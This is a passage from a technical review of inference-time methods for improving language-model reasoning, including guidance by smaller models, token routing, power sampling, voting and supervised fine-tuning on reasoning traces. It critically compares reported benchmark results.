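Most of these scores are averages over 32 runs, so they are less noisy than most in this literature, but the untuned models' scores come from one greedy answer per problem. On MATH-500, the guided model matches the RL-tuned 32B model, and its 2.5-point lead over the 14B guide is probably real. On AIME, it is still 9 points behind the tuned model, although that gap is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

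The guided model writes one answer per question, but each token passes through the 32B model and both 14B models. Together they have 60 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the RL-tuned 32B model. With about the same computation, the RL-tuned 14B model could write four answers and take a majority vote. Comparing the guided model with that vote would be a fairer test of whether the large untuned model is worth adding.

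A much smaller guide closes less of the gap to fine-tuning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided the untuned Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, this closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. On AIME 2025, the guided model scored 19.2% and the guide alone scored 18.8%.

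### A weight that changes with the token

A fixed weight works well for style because style is mostly local. A reply can become more polite sentence by sentence, and one clumsy word does little harm. In mathematics, however, one wrong sign can spoil everything after it. If guidance makes one token in a thousand worse and each such change ruins the solution, a 500-token solution has only a 61% chance of avoiding them all. Zhang and colleagues also point out that reasoning requires behaviour that spans many sentences, such as checking a result and going back.

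Even so, using a fixed weight did not hurt Ouyang and colleagues' method, which had similar accuracy on MATH-500 for any weight from about 0.3 to 1.5. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes few tokens. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the untuned 32B model solutions written by its RL-tuned version, the untuned model's first choice for the next token matched the solution about 95% of the time. The difference between tuned and untuned scores is therefore often small, and multiplying it by a fixed weight changes little. GenARM adds its reward model's full score at every token, so its weight matters more.

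Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the weight vary in *TARo* (token-level adaptive routing). They first train a reward model on step-by-step mathematics, then train a router, a small network that sets the reward model's weight at each token. According to WisPaper's *TARo* (2026), a summary of the paper, the router uses the reward model's and the frozen model's scores for the next token. It gives the reward model more weight on mathematical operators and on words that organise a solution, such as "Step" and "Case", and the frozen model more weight on words from the story, such as "students" and "profit".

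WisPaper lists these scores for a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. MedXpertQA is a test of medical reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | MedXpertQA (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| GenARM | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |

The largest gain in Rai and colleagues' abstract is 22.4 points on MATH-500, which is more than seven standard errors. TARo's lead over GenARM is 5.2 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The abstract's figure of up to 8.4 points over earlier token-level methods must come from a different comparison. The benefit of the varying weight is clearer outside mathematics, where GenARM made the model worse at following instructions and TARo did not. The medical gain of 0.2 points is negligible.

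The frozen model was probably not strictly a base model, because Ouyang and colleagues measured only 26.2% on MATH-500 for the much larger untuned Llama-3.1-70B. If Rai and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TARo would match ordinary best-of-8 sampling, which brought that model to 52.2% in Wang, Cai and colleagues' tests. TARo would need only a single answer, but it would run a second model for every token. The abstract compares TARo with the frozen model and other token-level methods, but not with a model fine-tuned on the same mathematics.

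Rai and colleagues also report that their reward model and router work with larger models without retraining, and WisPaper describes a transfer from 8B to 70B. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) extends routing to several expert models. Its router is trained to choose between experts using the tokens on which they disagree, and it adds a correction of its own. Routing can also save computation. *R2R* switches between a 1.5B and a 32B reasoning model and beats a 14B one while using an average of 5.6 billion parameters per token. All three models had already been tuned for reasoning.

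### Training the guide or the model itself

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoner*, compared guidance with fine-tuning on the same problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model while it guided a frozen larger one, so that it learned which additions to the larger model's scores led to correct answers. In a separate run, they trained all the larger model's weights instead. Both runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The starting models were Instruct versions, which had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison is between guidance and one further round of training. The reported results are averages over five mathematics tests.

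| Frozen model and guide | Frozen model alone (%) | Frozen model guided (%) | All weights trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1B guide | 24.7 | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 1.5B guide | 33.7 | 42.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5B guide | not given | 49.7 | 48.9 |

The guided Llama model's large lead depends partly on how the models chose their tokens. Kim and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6. When the fully trained Llama model instead always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding), its score on GSM8K rose from 65.1% to 77.3%, nearly level with the guided model's 77.5% under sampling. On MATH-500, the guided model's lead fell from 12.7 points to 6.8.

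Kim and colleagues think that full training made the model brittle, while the frozen model kept its range of good answers. But guidance may have done better simply because adding the scores of two similar models makes the most likely tokens even more likely, much as a lower temperature does. If the two sets of scores were identical, adding them at a temperature of 0.6 would be the same as using one set at 0.3. Adding an untrained 1.5B guide raised Qwen2.5-3B from 44.2% to 50.6% on MATH-500. The training settings also favoured guidance, because Kim and colleagues penalised the fully trained model for moving away from its starting point but did not penalise the guide.

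The 7B result is easier to believe. Guidance and full training differ by 0.8 points on average, and each scores higher on some of the tests. A 1.5B guide apparently learns about as much from this amount of reinforcement learning as the 7B model does. The guided model still writes one answer at inference. In a speed test with Llama models, the guide made each token take 58% longer, or 6% longer with a technique that checks several tokens at once.

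Moving a trained guide to a different model works less well. The 1.5B guide trained with Qwen2.5-3B raised the average of Qwen2.5-14B from 51.1% to 53.6%. A Llama guide lowered a Qwen model's average from 35.6% to 18.3%, because the two families divide text into different tokens and the program matches them imperfectly. Guiding with the difference between two small models seems to work better across model families. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen pair to guide models from three other families, and MATH-500 accuracy rose in every case. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the mismatch by converting all the models' predictions to bytes. This allowed a tuned and an untuned 1B OLMo 2 model to guide the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, and the guided model beat both the unguided 8B model and the small tuned one.

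### When guidance does harm

In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested a method that guides a large frozen model only when it is unsure. If the model's most likely next token has a probability below 0.4, the program takes a token from a small tuned model instead. On 100 GSM8K questions, the choice of small model made a large difference. The last column shows the same large models after fine-tuning.

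| Untuned model | Alone (%) | Qwen3-1.7B guide (%) | Gemma-3-1B guide (%) | Llama-3.2-1B guide (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 27 | 59 | 58 | 87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32 | 54 | 66 | 67 | 86 |

Every guide helped here, but none brought the model close to its fine-tuned version. A guide can also help on one test and harm on another. Guidance from Qwen raised Gemma's GSM8K score by 22 points but lowered its TruthfulQA score from 58% to 40%. When Qwen guided a larger Qwen model, the results were poor on all six tests in the study.

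The best warning sign was how often the program used the guide. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six tests. A user could measure this rate on a few questions without an answer key. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad token from the guide leaves the frozen model in an unfamiliar position, where it is unsure again and receives more bad tokens. But limiting the guide to 15% of tokens lowered accuracy for all four pairs they tried, so frequent guidance is probably a sign of a poor match rather than the main cause of the errors.

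They also checked whether the guide's suggestions were among the frozen model's 50 most likely tokens. This overlap did not predict success, but with only nine pairs of models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions instead of just taking the guide's token. The guide's weight is roughly its highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. If the guide's highest probability is 0.6 and the frozen model's is 0.3, the guide gets two thirds of the weight. BlendIn scored up to 4 points higher than the simpler method on the 100 GSM8K questions, but on the full test the two methods scored the same for all three model pairs. Gan and colleagues also report two different full-test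 scores, 29% and 12%, for Qwen guiding Llama with BlendIn's default settings. So there is little evidence that blending fixes bad guidance in mathematics.

### Guidance at each reasoning step

A model with token-level guidance can't take back what it has written. WisPaper notes that TARo sometimes follows a wrong strategy to the end for this reason. Searching over reasoning steps lets the program abandon a bad start:

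1. The model writes several versions of the first step.
2. A process reward model scores each one.
3. The program keeps the best few and discards the rest.
4. The model writes several continuations of each partial solution that remains.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

For the coat question, a good process reward model would give "The two changes cancel" a low score, and the program would drop that step before the language model wrote any more. An outcome reward model scores only complete solutions, so it would not find the mistake until the language model had finished writing.

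Suppose a problem takes six steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the solution. A single attempt succeeds 26% of the time. Sampling four complete attempts and choosing among them with a perfect checker raises this to 70%. If the program instead samples four versions of each step and a perfect process reward model picks one, the model writes the same amount of text as in four complete attempts but succeeds 99% of the time. If the process reward model picks a correct step only 90% of the time, success falls to 53%, because an error at any step ruins the solution. Keeping several partial solutions reduces this risk, because the correct one need not rank first at every step.

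In real systems too, the quality of the process reward model determines how well and how efficiently the search works, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). A wider search also gives the program more chances to find a bad step that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, as happens with best-of-n. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where process reward models are less reliable and an untuned model most needs help.

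*Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) proposes using more computation on some steps than on others. A controller uses the scores of the current partial solutions to choose how to expand the search. Reinforcement learning trains it to find steps with high, clearly separated scores, since the separation makes ranking mistakes less likely. The large model stays frozen, but the system depends on two trained parts, the process reward model and the controller.

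## Can a base model match reinforcement learning without any reward?

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, without outside preferences from a reward model or tuned guide. It raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning on the same model. However, sampling at a low temperature, which needs no extra computation, already gave 69.0%.

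### The model's own likelihood as a reward

Power sampling aims to draw whole answers from the power distribution,

p(y|x)^α / Z(x),

where α is greater than 1 and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Karan and Du set α to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely.

The distribution proportional to p(y|x)^α is a reward-tilted distribution with an unusual reward, the model's own log-likelihood. If r(x, y) is log p(y|x) and β is 1/(α − 1), then exp(r/β) equals p(y|x)^(α − 1), and multiplying by p(y|x) gives p(y|x)^α. The method therefore belongs with inference-time alignment, even though it uses no one's preferences. Because the reward is computed from the model itself, the method needs no answer key, training data or second model.

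According to one theory, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give its most likely solutions more often and teaches it few new ones. Karan and Du found some support for this when they scored answers by their likelihood under the base model. The RL-tuned model's answers clustered near the top of the range. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, a program might do the same at inference.

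However, power sampling can help only where the likelier answers tend to be correct. If a model's most likely answer to the coat question is £48, which is wrong, raising α makes that mistake more common.

### How it differs from a low temperature

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α and rescales the results at each step to add up to one. Power sampling applies the same exponent to the probabilities of whole answers and rescales only once. The two methods can favour different answers, as in this example with two-token answers and α = 2.

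| Answer | Original probability | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The power distribution squares the probability of each answer and then adds. The first token a gets a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 and b gets 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so a is more likely. Low temperature adds first and then squares. It gives a the same 0.194 but gives b a weight of (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314. It even makes the most likely answer, ab, less likely than before. (Karan and Du use a similar example, but their probabilities add up to only 0.9.)

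*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to reasoning, in which a model has to add 2 and 2. The model guesses immediately 60% of the time, and 55% of those guesses are right. Otherwise it plans a calculation first and is right 95% of the time. Plain sampling is right 71% of the time overall. With α = 4, low temperature makes the model guess even more often and raises accuracy only to 74%, while the power distribution makes a planned correct answer the most likely outcome and raises accuracy to 86%.

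### How the sampler works

Like QAlign, Karan and Du's sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It builds the answer in up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens each.

1. The model writes the next block at a temperature of 1/α, which is 0.25.
2. The program picks a random point anywhere in the answer so far.
3. The model rewrites everything from that point to the end of the current block, at the same temperature.
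4. The program accepts or rejects the new version.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat ten times, and then the model starts the next block.

Let q be the probability of writing a given ending at the low temperature. The program accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)]).

Low-temperature sampling produces some endings more often than others, and the q terms correct for this. In the two-token example, suppose the current answer is ba and the model rewrites it from the start as ab. The ratio is (0.44² × 0.31)/(0.28² × 0.38) ≈ 2, so the program always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change half the time.

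Power sampling returns only the final version instead of ending with a vote as QAlign does, so it doesn't require tasks with short answers that can be counted. Unlike QAlign, it requires the model's token probabilities.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few rewrites. In Karan and Du's tests on MATH-500, two rewriting steps per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points compared with none. Going from two steps to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points, and further steps made little difference. Accuracy was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more. With ten steps, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as plain sampling.

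### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, using models trained on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Each method returns one answer per question.

| Model and method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
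| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
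| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling beat plain sampling by 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but changing the temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of those points. The remaining 5.8 points are about two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. For the other two models, temperature accounts for 63% and 72% of the gain. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is therefore a weak baseline for mathematics.

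GRPO leads power sampling by 3 to 4 points on MATH-500 for both Qwen models. Each gap is within the noise, but both favor GRPO. On GPQA, the largest difference between the two methods is seven questions out of 198.

Karan and Du claim that power sampling can beat GRPO outside mathematics, by up to 59.8 points on HumanEval. That figure comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, for which the GRPO run seems to have failed. After GRPO, the model's HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4%, and it solved only three more problems on MATH-500, even though it had been trained on that kind of problem. It also isn't a base model, since its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. For the two Qwen models, power sampling solved 6 and 10 more HumanEval problems than GRPO, and both differences are within the noise. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so these results don't show how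 power sampling compares with reinforcement learning that trains a model on programming.

Karan and Du's HumanEval scores for plain sampling are also doubtful. Two Qwen models have identical scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B with plain sampling, which is nearly twice Karan and Du's figure and also above their power-sampling score. For Phi-3.5, it reports that low-temperature sampling (65.9%) scored slightly higher than the original power sampler (62.8%).

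Later papers often reprint Karan and Du's MATH-500 scores, so their agreement with the original result is not independent evidence. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran the original sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight random seeds in *Sample Where You Struggle*. It averaged 72.1% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, so the original 74.8% was probably a lucky run or depended on some detail of the set-up. On GPQA, it averaged 33.9%, no better than Karan and Du's low-temperature score. If 72.1% is the right figure for MATH-500, power sampling is about 3 points better than low temperature and about 6 points worse than GRPO, and the gap to GRPO is more than two standard errors.

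Even so, *PreSTO* (October 2026), a paper on speeding up the sampler, repeats the original claim, describing power sampling as competitive with GRPO.

### Faster versions

The original sampler is slow because it must finish each rewrite before starting the next. Three methods from 2026 are designed to sample from the same distribution with less waiting.

Scalable Power Sampling, by Ji and colleagues, looks ahead at possible continuations instead of rewriting. The paper proves that the power distribution's probability for a next token is proportional to p(token)^α · ζ(token), where ζ is the sum of p(continuation)^α over every possible continuation. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 for a, which has only one continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ. To estimate ζ, the program takes eight candidates for what comes next, samples eight continuations of each,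 and measures how likely those continuations are. A statistical correction reduces the bias from using so few samples.

Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, generates 64 answers in parallel at a low temperature. Each answer has a weight, which falls most when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. When the weights become too uneven, the program copies answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. At the end, it picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The exponent rises from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that the program doesn't discard too many answers early on. Without this gradual increase, accuracy fell by about 2 points.

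Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, by Guo and colleagues, keeps the rewriting but concentrates it where entropy is high, meaning the model's next-token probabilities were spread over many options. It skips blocks in which every token was nearly certain, starts most rewrites near high-entropy tokens, and generates five candidate endings at each step. One version can rewrite any earlier text, while a faster one rewrites only the current block.

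The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last two are averages over eight runs.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | Speed compared with the original sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Original sampler, first report | 74.8 | 1 |
| Original sampler, mean of eight reruns | 72.1 | 1 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | about 11 times faster |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | about 12 times faster |
| Entropy-Guided, any earlier text | 74.6 | 1.1 times faster |
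| Entropy-Guided, current block only | 73.8 | 3.6 times faster |

The three groups used different software, so the speed-ups are only roughly comparable. The accuracy gains over the first report are too small to be meaningful. Guo and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they ran both samplers themselves. Their slower version beat the original by a statistically significant 2.5 points, but they found no clear gain on GPQA, or on HumanEval at the settings they recommend. Their results also suggest the original's ten steps per block may be too few. When they used one candidate ending at a time in the current block, increasing the steps from 10 to 50 raised accuracy from 71.6% to 75.1%.

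Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC beats GRPO by 22 points on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B. But their GRPO score of 56.1% is the same as Karan and Du's, and below the 64.0% that Azizi and colleagues measured for the untrained model. The GRPO and untrained-model scores probably come from different test set-ups, in which case the 22-point lead means very little.

Power sampling may recover less of the benefit of reinforcement learning in larger models. Ji and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-32B's score from 68.2% at low temperature to 74.8%. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the score of a model of this size from 68.6% with greedy answers to 81.3%. The gain from power sampling was about half as large, though the two studies used different set-ups. Ji and colleagues' method added only 1 point on a DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with GRPO, as one would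 expect if there was little left to sharpen.

### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers never get close to the power distribution and succeed for the simpler reason that they pick answers to which the model assigns high probability.

In a 400-step run with a high α, the original sampler accepted almost only rewrites that raised the likelihood, then got stuck. A rejection is nearly certain when two versions of a long passage differ greatly in likelihood, and α magnifies the difference. In a test of Power-SMC with 64 parallel answers, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the answers were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. By the end, all the surviving answers shared one of six beginnings.

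They then tested whether plain selection would do as well. One version of best-of-n returned the answer with the highest total likelihood, and another used the average log-likelihood per token. A third version wrote 16 answers in parallel, kept the four likeliest beginnings after every 64 tokens, and copied them to get back to 16. The MATH-500 results were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (%) |
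|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-n, total likelihood | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n, average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

On the base model, Power-SMC gained 7.5 points over low temperature, and best-of-n with copying gained 6.9. So selecting likely beginnings works about as well as trying to sample from the power distribution. Ordinary best-of-n recovered only about half of the gain when it selected by average likelihood and none when it selected by total likelihood. Azizi and colleagues also found that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 by total likelihood, by 4 to 5 points on both Qwen models. Selecting during writing, as both Power-SMC and copying do, seems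 to matter. On GPQA, copying was slightly less accurate than low temperature for all three models, while Power-SMC made almost no difference.

Talwar and colleagues did not measure the original sampler's accuracy, so their table is direct evidence only about Power-SMC. Their evidence against the original sampler is about its behavior.

In their last experiment, Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the power distribution, using each model's own log-likelihood as the reward. If the power distribution were the source of the gains, a closer approximation should do better. The fine-tuned Instruct model had the best scores on both tests, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, but its 3-point lead over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 is only about one standard error. Phi-3.5 did worse after this training than with Power-SMC. The base model collapsed into very short answers, and they did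 not report a score for it.

The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution. A worked solution can usually be written in many ways, so each wording gets only a small share of the probability. Suppose the model in Ji and colleagues' example could word the planned solution in ten equally likely ways. Plain sampling would still be right 71% of the time. But with α = 4, each wording's probability would shrink so much that planned solutions would almost disappear, and accuracy would fall to 69%. A short guess keeps its advantage because it has few possible wordings. Real solutions are hundreds of tokens long and can be worded in vastly more ways.

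The original sampler shows no such preference for short answers. Karan and Du report that its answers on MATH-500 average 679 tokens, compared with 600 for plain sampling. They used the mathematics version of the model, while Talwar and colleagues used the general one. Even so, the result is a strong sign that the sampler stops well short of its target, and that stopping short is useful.

Fine-tuning isn't a perfect test of the target either. Talwar and colleagues can measure whether training brings the model closer to the power distribution, but not how far away it still is, because that would require Z(x). The fine-tuned model also has to use the same weights for every question. Their results undermine the explanation for the accuracy Karan and Du measured, but not the measurements themselves. There is little reason to think a more exact power sampler would reason better.

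### Power sampling and voting

Taking a majority vote over several answers also needs no reward. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH-500, 3 points above their power sampler and about the same as GRPO's 78.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, about 4 points below power sampling. However, the tuned models could use a majority vote too.

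Yang, Sun and Ma argue in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (August 2026) that combining power sampling with voting can backfire. The combination looks attractive because Karan and Du found that repeated power samples cover more correct answers than repeated GRPO samples.

Suppose a model gives the correct result a total probability of 40%, with 30% on one solution and 1% on each of ten others. A single wrong solution has 31%, and 29 other wrong results have 1% each. A vote over many samples would return the correct result, by 40% to 31%. With α = 4, the 1% solutions become negligible, leaving the main correct solution with about 47% and the main wrong one with about 53%. A single answer is more likely to be correct than before, but a vote now returns the wrong result.

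To test this, Yang and colleagues drew eight ordinary answers to each question and counted them in two ways. A plain vote gave each answer equal weight, while a power-weighted vote gave each a weight of p^(α − 1), with α = 4. The second is the importance sampling method described earlier for rewards. The table shows their results on 498 olympiad-style mathematics problems, including those for SoftSat, their proposed repair.

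| Model | One answer (%) | Plain vote (%) | Power-weighted vote (%) | SoftSat vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |

Power weighting lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 18.5 points compared with a plain vote. It also lowered all three models' accuracy on a physics test by 2 to 7 points. On programming problems, where the final answer was the response most similar to the others, it raised two models' scores by 1 to 2 points and lowered the third's.

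The size of the Nemotron loss is probably due more to the weighting than to power sampling. If the log-likelihoods of two answers differ by 5, a weight of p³ makes the likelier one count e¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 million times as much as the other. With answers of up to 16,384 tokens, larger differences must be common. The vote then effectively returns the answer with the highest total likelihood, which will often be one of the shortest. Talwar and colleagues found that this rule did no better than low-temperature sampling on a base model. For Nemotron, it did worse than taking the first answer.

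Yang and colleagues checked their weighting against repeated runs of Power-SMC, and the results agreed on 99.6% of 1,118 questions. But they weighted answers that Power-SMC had already produced, not ordinary samples, and accuracy was about 91% either way. The check therefore doesn't show that eight fresh power samples would have lost 18 points on the olympiad problems. The experiments used chat templates, so the models had probably all been tuned already. That means the study doesn't test whether a base model can match reinforcement learning.

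The comparison with single answers is closer to Karan and Du's claim. On the mathematics problems, selecting one of eight answers by likelihood beat a single ordinary answer by 2 to 4 points for Qwen3.5 and Ministral, but a plain vote over the same eight did better. When answers can be tallied, voting is therefore a better use of existing samples than power weighting.

SoftSat weights each answer by its likelihood rank among the answers to the same question. The weight rises with rank, then levels off, so the most likely answer counts less than twice as much as the least likely. This prevents one answer from deciding the vote and keeps the effect similar across questions. Across the nine combinations of model and test, SoftSat beat a plain vote in five, tied in one and lost in three, with differences from −1.0 to +1.5 points. It avoids the damage from power weighting mainly by staying close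 to a plain vote.

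## How do inference-time methods compare with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions?

Unlike voting or power sampling, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions can lead a model to give answers it would almost never have given before. In two studies, of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, SFT did better than drawing 64 or 256 answers from the original model. But the quality of SFT varies widely, and in another study it did worse than a vote over eight answers.

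### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

Each training example contains a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer. The trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, including its false starts and checks. Developers usually collect traces by giving questions to a stronger model, the teacher. They then train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce what the teacher wrote, which is called distillation.

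For a question x and a trace with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training loss is

−log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₂|x, y₁) − … − log p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

During supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, not its own. The loss weights every token equally and doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right.

SFT can teach the student solutions it would rarely sample, because a token adds most to the loss when the student gives it a low probability. Suppose a problem depends on a substitution that the student uses once in 100,000 attempts. Sampling would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of including it. But if a training trace uses the substitution, the loss on that step is log(100,000) ≈ 11.5, compared with 0.7 for a step the student would take half the time, so training pushes the student strongly towards it. After enough such traces, the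 student might use the substitution in one attempt out of ten, and 30 samples would then give the same 95% chance.

The same applies to facts the student doesn't know. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models with varying amounts of thinking and found that more thinking was not yet an effective way to answer questions that depend on knowledge.

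Reasoning traces take a lot of computation to train on because they are long. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, report that they are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning answers. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set. For the same amount of computation, training on ordinary answers usually worked as well or better. Traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

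### What 1,000 traces can do

The best-known small experiment is by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They then removed questions with formatting faults and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors. (Muennighoff and colleagues call this starting point their base model, but Alibaba had already tuned it to follow instructions.)

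They also changed how the tuned model, s1-32B, answers, using a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop thinking, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. The program can also cut thinking short by inserting the end marker early.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
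| After SFT on 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After SFT, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. On MATH-500, it added 43 correct answers, a gain of more than four standard errors, while budget forcing added two. On AIME, SFT added seven correct answers out of 30 and budget forcing added two more, so the often-quoted rise from 50% to 57% through longer thinking is a difference of two problems. Budget forcing's gain on GPQA, six questions out of 198, is also within the noise. On AIME, budget forcing had stopped helping by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

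However, part of what SFT contributed was extra inference. Training taught the model to write long traces, averaging about 7,300 thinking tokens at its best AIME score, and to use the added computation for checking and backtracking instead of separate attempts.

The choice of examples mattered mainly on AIME, the hardest test, where training on 1,000 randomly picked traces gave 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected set. On MATH-500, the scores were 90.6% and 93.0%. Training on all 59,000 traces took 56 times as much computation and gave no clear benefit on any of the three tests.

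Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that SFT only activated this ability. The small number of examples fits this idea. So does the high share of wrong examples, nearly half, since the model can't have learned many correct results from the wrong ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) covers the same experiment but makes the stronger claim that the result reveals this.

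An ability can be present in this sense even if sampling doesn't elicit it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction computed from the base model's internal activity made the fine-tuned model backtrack, but no direction tested had that effect on the base model. Fine-tuning seems to put something already in the base model to a new use. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that tuning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and describes a test in which signals from a tuned model determine when to steer a base model. This steering doesn't change the base model's weights, but it still requires a tuned model.

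### Sampling and fine-tuning from the same model

Few studies compare an inference-time method with SFT on the same reasoning test, starting from the same checkpoint. In many comparisons with "trained" or "aligned" models, including those for TPO and TSAN, the models were preference-tuned.

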